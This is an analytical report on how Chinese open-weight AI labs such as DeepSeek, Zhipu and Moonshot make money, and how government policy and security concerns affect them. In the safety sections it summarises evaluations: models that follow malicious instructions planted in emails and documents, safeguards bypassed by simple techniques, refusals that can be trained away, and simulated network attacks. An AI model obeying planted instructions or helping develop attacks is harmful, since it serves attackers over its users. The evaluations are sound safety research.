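DeepSeek has no cloud business for its open models to bring customers to. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why it publishes its models in interviews with the Chinese business publication 36Kr in May 2023 and July 2024. In the first, he said he wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, and didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology.

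Liang went further in the second interview, arguing that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that even OpenAI hadn't stopped others from catching up, though its models were closed. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned together, which others couldn't get by downloading its models. He also said that the company loses nothing by publishing, that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that a company known for sharing attracts good people.

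Robin Li drew nearly the opposite conclusion. But a six-month lead might be worth protecting if it is as valuable as Li thought, even if Liang is right that it can't last.

Epoch AI estimated that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Tiezhen Wang said on a podcast listed by Brapodd that open releases give researchers public credit for their work and make it easier for them to change jobs. That helps DeepSeek hire people despite the lower pay, but it also helps competitors find and poach them.

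Liang's claim that publishing costs nothing was easier to defend in 2024, when DeepSeek had few paying customers to lose.

### How DeepSeek pays for its research

High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded, funded DeepSeek for its first few years. It had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research before American export controls cut off the supply. In 2023 Liang said that venture capitalists would want a quick route to profits, which didn't suit a company doing basic research. A hedge fund he controlled could wait longer for a return.

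However, each new model needs more chips. In April 2026, AI Proem relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek was seeking outside investment at a valuation above $10 billion. DeepSeek has since turned to outside investors and is planning a stock market listing. Liang has been free to ignore profits partly because he answered to no one else, and a listing would reduce that freedom.

DeepSeek appears to make money on what it sells. In March 2025 it calculated that a day's use of its models would bring in about 6.5 times what the chips cost, or a gross margin of roughly 85%. That figure was theoretical because DeepSeek priced every token at the R1 rate, although many people used the chatbot free or paid a lower rate. *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) points out that charging everyone the R1 rate would also have driven many of them away.

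A more useful estimate, from the Epoch AI report that 张 summarised, puts the gross margin on DeepSeek's V4 models at 70–80%, counting only API sales, about three times Zhipu's. DeepSeek earns this margin at very low prices. Fortune reported in July 2026 that a million output tokens cost about $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $15 on Kimi K3.

Epoch also estimated that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's margin is calculated only on that share. If customers spend $100 on its models, about $92 goes to other hosts and $8 to DeepSeek, which spends around $2 on serving its customers and keeps $6.

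The two may have a common cause. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power for training, according to Epoch, which leaves few chips for customers. So it can't serve most of the demand for its own models. But it can keep its remaining chips busy and doesn't need to sell tokens at a loss to attract more users, and its engineering is efficient.

The 8% probably describes only some buyers of DeepSeek's models. Estimates of DeepSeek's annualized revenue range from about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. If that were 8% of all spending on its models, the total would be between $6 billion and $12.5 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the $10.7 billion that Rhodium estimated for seven leading Chinese developers combined.

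If all of DeepSeek's revenue earned a 70–80% margin, its gross profit would be between $350 million and $800 million a year. That might be enough to fund research on the scale of MiniMax's, which cost about $600 million a year at the rate MiniMax was spending in early 2026. Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu can fund that much research from its own sales. But DeepSeek also has to run a free chatbot with about 130 million monthly users, and its search for investors suggests that it wants to spend more than it earns.

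### ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei

ByteDance has published some smaller models, such as Seed-OSS, but not its main Doubao models or its video generator, Seedance 2.0. It sells access to these through its cloud and also profits from them through advertising. Seedance has made short online dramas much cheaper to produce. According to 张, about 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them AI-generated, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. The producers then buy ads on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to find viewers. Spending on ads for AI dramas on ByteDance's platforms peaked at about 120 million yuan a day. Even half that rate would come to around $3 billion a year, not far short of what ByteDance earns from selling model access.

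ByteDance could release Seedance openly and still sell advertising, but rival video platforms could then offer the same tool. A free download would also bring in fewer users than ByteDance already has.

Tencent makes most of its money from games, advertising and the services around WeChat, its messaging app. It has published several of its Hunyuan models, but in April 2026 it offered the flagship versions only through its own cloud, ChinaTalk reported. It also gets attention by letting people use a model free on its own servers. Its Hy3 model was one of two whose free tiers drove a jump of about 150% in weekly token use on OpenRouter, according to Sinolytics. A free tier attracts developers much as open weights do, and Tencent can end it at any time. A free tier costs money to run, but a company that spent 65.1 billion yuan on equipment and buildings in a single quarter, more than Alibaba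 did, can more easily afford it.

Huawei has the simplest reason to favour open models, since it sells chips. It has published some of its Pangu models and sells industry-specific versions through its cloud. But it gains just as much when other companies' models run well on its Ascend chips, and open weights let its engineers adapt those models themselves. Zhang reported that Huawei's Ascend business was among 16 chipmakers and developer groups that announced support for MiniMax's H3 video model on the day of its release. AI Proem's *Part 1* repeats a rumour that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips. If that's true, DeepSeek did some of the work of making Huawei's chips more useful.

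### Did labs close their models because they needed money?

In April 2026 ChinaTalk argued that China's AI companies were turning to closed models because "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money". Its evidence included Alibaba's spring releases and GLM-5-Turbo, which Zhipu offered only as a closed service. ChinaTalk pointed out that American laboratories could raise tens of billions of dollars, and that Gulf investors had put roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. It argued that small open models might help a company find customers abroad but wouldn't pay for enormous data centres.

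This was a poor forecast for the following months. Between late July and the end of August, Moonshot published Kimi K3, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max and Zhipu published GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax opened its video model H3, although video was one of the areas where it had kept its models closed.

ChinaTalk's explanation holds up better than its forecast. Zhipu's two largest fundraisings came after the article appeared, and a company with billions of yuan in the bank can afford to give more away. Moonshot's demand that large hosts pay for K3 suggests that it still needed money, but that this changed only the terms on which it released the model.

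Qwen4-Max is a problem for both. It fits the forecast, since a leading laboratory did close its best model. But Alibaba has a huge shopping business and needs income from models less than Zhipu or Moonshot does, so a shortage of money doesn't convincingly explain the decision. Alibaba is still under some financial pressure. Its September results show a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, after its investment in data centres. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article predicted a slow shift over several years to a mixture of open and closed models, and that prediction has so far been more accurate than the article's headline.

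People in the industry offered AI Proem a different explanation. If only two laboratories have strong models, both can keep them closed and charge high prices. With three or more, any one of them can publish its model to take profits away from the others, and a laboratory with little revenue of its own has the least to lose by doing so. Publishing a model limits what the others can charge, as the 2024 price war did. This explains the rush of open releases in the summer. It is also compatible with a paid model such as Qwen4-Max, because a company can still charge for a model it believes is clearly better than any free alternative.

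The argument depends on at least one strong laboratory continuing to release its best models openly. DeepSeek has been the most dependable candidate because its prices are low and its founder said in 2024 that it would not go closed. Once it has outside shareholders, they may ask why the companies that host its models should collect most of the money.

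## How government support and security restrictions affect the business

DeepSeek's future shareholders may want it to release less, but the Chinese government has so far encouraged open models. Observers disagree about whether that encouragement includes funding.

### What Beijing has promised and what it has paid for

China's State Council, or cabinet, published its AI Plus policy in August 2025. The policy mainly aims to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It also backs open-source communities, encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits, and calls for open projects with international influence, but it doesn't promise labs anything for publishing their weights. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is even vaguer. It has a line about improving "open-source operating mechanisms", but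 ChinaTalk pointed out that the line doesn't mention AI.

Luong (2026) argues that open models serve an industrial strategy in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A manufacturer can adapt a small open model to a narrow job, such as inspecting parts, without training one from scratch. Using the model produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, and that data helps to train better models for more factories. In one Guangdong factory, AI inspection cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year.

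If this works, China as a whole can gain from open models even while the labs lose money. But the factory keeps the savings, and usually the data too, since Alibaba can't see what the factory learns from its own copy of Qwen. Luong acknowledges that sharing data is difficult and cites a complaint from Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, that China's good data is "fragmented and scattered".

Luong leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or drifted into it because chips were scarce. The timing somewhat supports the second view. By Luong's count, open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before AI Plus. However, a 2017 national plan had already encouraged open-source platforms.

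The forms of support that Luong and others describe differ in what they do for a lab:

| Support | Effect on a lab | Only for open models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power discounts of up to 50% for data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Cuts costs | No |
| Subsidies for customers who use models through an API or buy a model licence | Adds revenue | No |
| Investment by state funds | Covers losses | No |
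| Spending on open-source AI by Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou | Covers some development costs | Yes |
| Praise for open source in national plans | Mostly changes what companies say | Yes |

Luong puts local spending on open-source AI in the "millions", while MiniMax alone spends over $10 million a week on research. The larger kinds of support would help a lab just as much if it kept its models closed.

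Electricity discounts also help less than their size suggests. If electricity made up a tenth of Zhipu's serving costs, halving its price would raise the company's API margin from 24.6% to only about 28%. Data centres in the three discount regions were using just 20–30% of their capacity in mid-2025, and the cost of idle chips can easily exceed the savings on electricity.

ChinaTalk concluded in April 2026 that money for open source "hasn't materialized", and that the Chinese state had put hundreds of billions into chips but had barely begun to support labs. By contrast, a joint report that November by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China argued that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were sustaining the leading labs through heavy losses. The committees also quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described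 a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

The two accounts partly cover different things, since ChinaTalk was looking for money to support open models and the committees counted any state support. The state has certainly given some. In March 2025, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. That was a lot for a company of Zhipu's size, but only a fifteenth of what it raised from selling shares in July 2026. The academy researchers' phrase shows that some people in the Chinese system hope to make foreigners dependent. It is weak evidence that Zhipu or Moonshot publishes weights for that reason, since both also have commercial reasons to do so.

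### Draft export controls that favour published weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover access through APIs, websites or apps, and would exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the draft's thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit, but only ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted, because the other two have public weights.

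Baidu could still sell ERNIE 5.0 to foreigners over an API, but it would need a licence to install the model on a foreign bank's machines or to let Amazon host it. The controls would shut closed models out of part of the foreign market, which would give their developers a modest reason to release them openly.

New open models are a harder case, because a model isn't public until its developer releases it. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases might need approval first. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. For now the burden is mostly paperwork, as companies must register certain transfers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so within a week, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

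A stricter policy could seriously hurt the labs. Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad and would be unlikely to survive such a rule without changing its business.

The draft also restricts deals that would put Chinese AI technology under foreign control. China had already blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded startup Manus for $2 billion or more in April 2026. If foreign takeovers are no longer possible, investors in a loss-making lab depend even more on the stock market to get their money back.

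### How Chinese experts weigh openness against misuse

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, treats this as a reason to be careful with open models rather than to keep models closed. It warns that a flaw in an open base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can adapt open models for their own purposes.

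Other Chinese experts put more weight on the benefits. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued before the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that open models are safer because more people can examine them and fix problems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, agreed that problems are easier to spot in an open model but said that criminals can use it too. Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, quoted by Luong, argued that open models let companies share capabilities and spread the cost of development.

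Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. Wagner took it as a sign that Chinese labs were getting better at managing the risks.

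Zhipu said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse harmful tasks. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring and try to train away the refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but American government tests of other Chinese models also found gaps in safeguards.

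The delay left Zhipu with no competition from other hosts for two weeks. The weights were already public when Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its service in October, so Amazon was not sharing revenue with Zhipu just to get them, unless the two companies had agreed terms before the release.

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By that account, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Unlike request screening, this change stays in place when someone else runs the model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

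### What worries American officials

Americans object to Chinese models for several reasons, and only one of them goes away when an American company runs the model on its own servers.

| Concern | Does it remain with an American host? |
| --- | --- |
| Customers' data may reach China | No |
| The weights may contain security flaws or political censorship | Yes |
| Criminals or hostile governments may misuse the weights | Yes, even if no American company uses the model |
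| American companies may come to depend on Chinese developers | Partly: nobody can take back the current model, but the next one may be closed or expensive |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, has done the most useful work on flaws in the weights. Its parent agency, NIST, now calls it CAISSI. In 2025, it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did.

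CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favorable to Zhipu's model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to the model an American host would sell. It gave the model simulated emails, calendars and documents containing hidden instructions, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted an automated system that kept inventing new attacks for longer than other open models did, though not as long as American closed models.

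This is fairly good evidence that not every Chinese lab's models shared the weakness in DeepSeek's. The GLM-5.2 report did not cover censorship.

The results on misuse were worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

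CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 attempted a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 in September to be the most capable open model at cyberattacks so far.

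The gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks is also shrinking. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

In CAISI's tests, the cheaper GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best American models on school mathematics competitions and scored 75% on a well-known public programming test, against 81–90% for the American models. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This wider gap fits Robin Li's warning about tuning models to the tests, although PortBench may simply be harder. If customers see the same gap in their own work, American labs can keep charging more for demanding jobs even without government restrictions.

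### What the United States has restricted

By mid-November 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese open models. The mildest proposal would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use these models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. It would apply to companies like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb said that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Alibaba probably earns little or nothing from that use, so if publicity persuaded Airbnb to stop, the American providers could lose more revenue than Alibaba.

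Officials have also considered adding more labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts what others can supply to a company, such as chips, rather than what they can get from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, described this as a way to block American access to the labs' models. Zhipu's case suggests that listing doesn't do this, since Amazon still sells its model even though the company has been on the list since January 2025.

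A broader ban would need new rules or a new law. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology in January 2025, but Congress has not passed the bill. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also lists bans on government purchases among the measures being developed. Those bans would close a small market, though enforcement may be uneven. In September Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

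Officials have also threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility in July 2026, but no sanctions had followed by mid-November.

The restrictions on chips cost Chinese labs much more. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Labs that rented such chips abroad will have to find others, which will probably be slower or more expensive. This raises costs for both open and closed developers. But if an open lab runs short of chips, American companies can host its models for its foreign customers, whereas a closed lab would lose those customers to competitors.

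Neither kind of rule can undo a release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

### How far Chinese models changed American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models and argued that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The evidence linking the plan to DeepSeek's R1, released six months earlier, is mostly timing, though many people connected the two. The plan's passage on open models does not mention any Chinese lab. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency had already advised against restricting open weights, and JD Vance had defended open models as a senator. DeepSeek may have moved the government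 from tolerating open models to actively supporting them.

There is better evidence that Chinese open models influenced OpenAI. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that August. Altman then told CNBC that the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open models had been one important reason for the release, though not the only one.

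American open models give hosting companies an alternative to Chinese ones and could eventually take business away from Chinese labs, but there is little sign of this yet. Reuters noted that Chinese models held the top three places on OpenRouter in October 2026, and the House committees found that the United States still had no open model that matched them on both price and performance.

### Bans on apps and bans on weights

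Most foreign restrictions apply to DeepSeek's own service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February over privacy and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek made changes. Under both decisions, local companies could still run the weights on their own machines.

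They also could not prevent misuse. The House committees cited public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool with a DeepSeek model in a series of breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

Australia ordered government departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems in February 2025. The wording is broad enough to cover a copy of the weights on a government computer, but the order doesn't apply to private companies. Japan has tested Chinese models instead of banning them. Its AI Safety Institute evaluated GLM-5.3 and reported in October 2026 that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

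AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a 2025 version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba gained a prestigious user but earned no fee, because it had released the Qwen model under a free licence.

When a government blocks a developer's API but allows people to use its open weights, revenue moves to other companies that host the model. Suppose customers in one country spend $100 on an open model, $40 with the developer and $60 with other hosts. If the government blocks the developer's API and all its customers switch to those hosts, the hosts collect the full $100. The developer loses $40 of revenue and, at Zhipu's API margin, about $10 of gross profit, even though people use its model as much as before.

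The result changes if hosts pay the developer 30% of their sales, the most that Moonshot wants for K3. Before the ban, the developer would make $28, with $10 from its own customers and $18 from hosts. Afterwards it would make $30, all from hosts. But no host is known to pay 30%, and a government worried enough to block the API might block the payments too.
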